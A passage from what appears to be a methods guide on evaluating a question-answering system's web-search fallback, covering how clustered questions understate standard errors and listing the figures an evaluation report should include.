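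Questions that share a source also add hidden error. If ten questions come from the same page of the manual, a bad search for that page could spoil all ten, so they provide less information than ten independent questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the estimated error on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

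### Numbers to report

An evaluation of a web fallback should always report:

- the number of questions in each of the three groups, and each group's share of real traffic
- correct, wrong and declined answers for each group, with and without the fallback
- the trigger's recall and false-trigger rate
- grounding, separately for answers from the knowledge base and from the web
- the difference in accuracy between the fallback and the knowledge base alone, with its standard error and the number of runs
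- the dates of the searches, and how many correct answers came from leaked pages
- the average number of web searches and seconds per question
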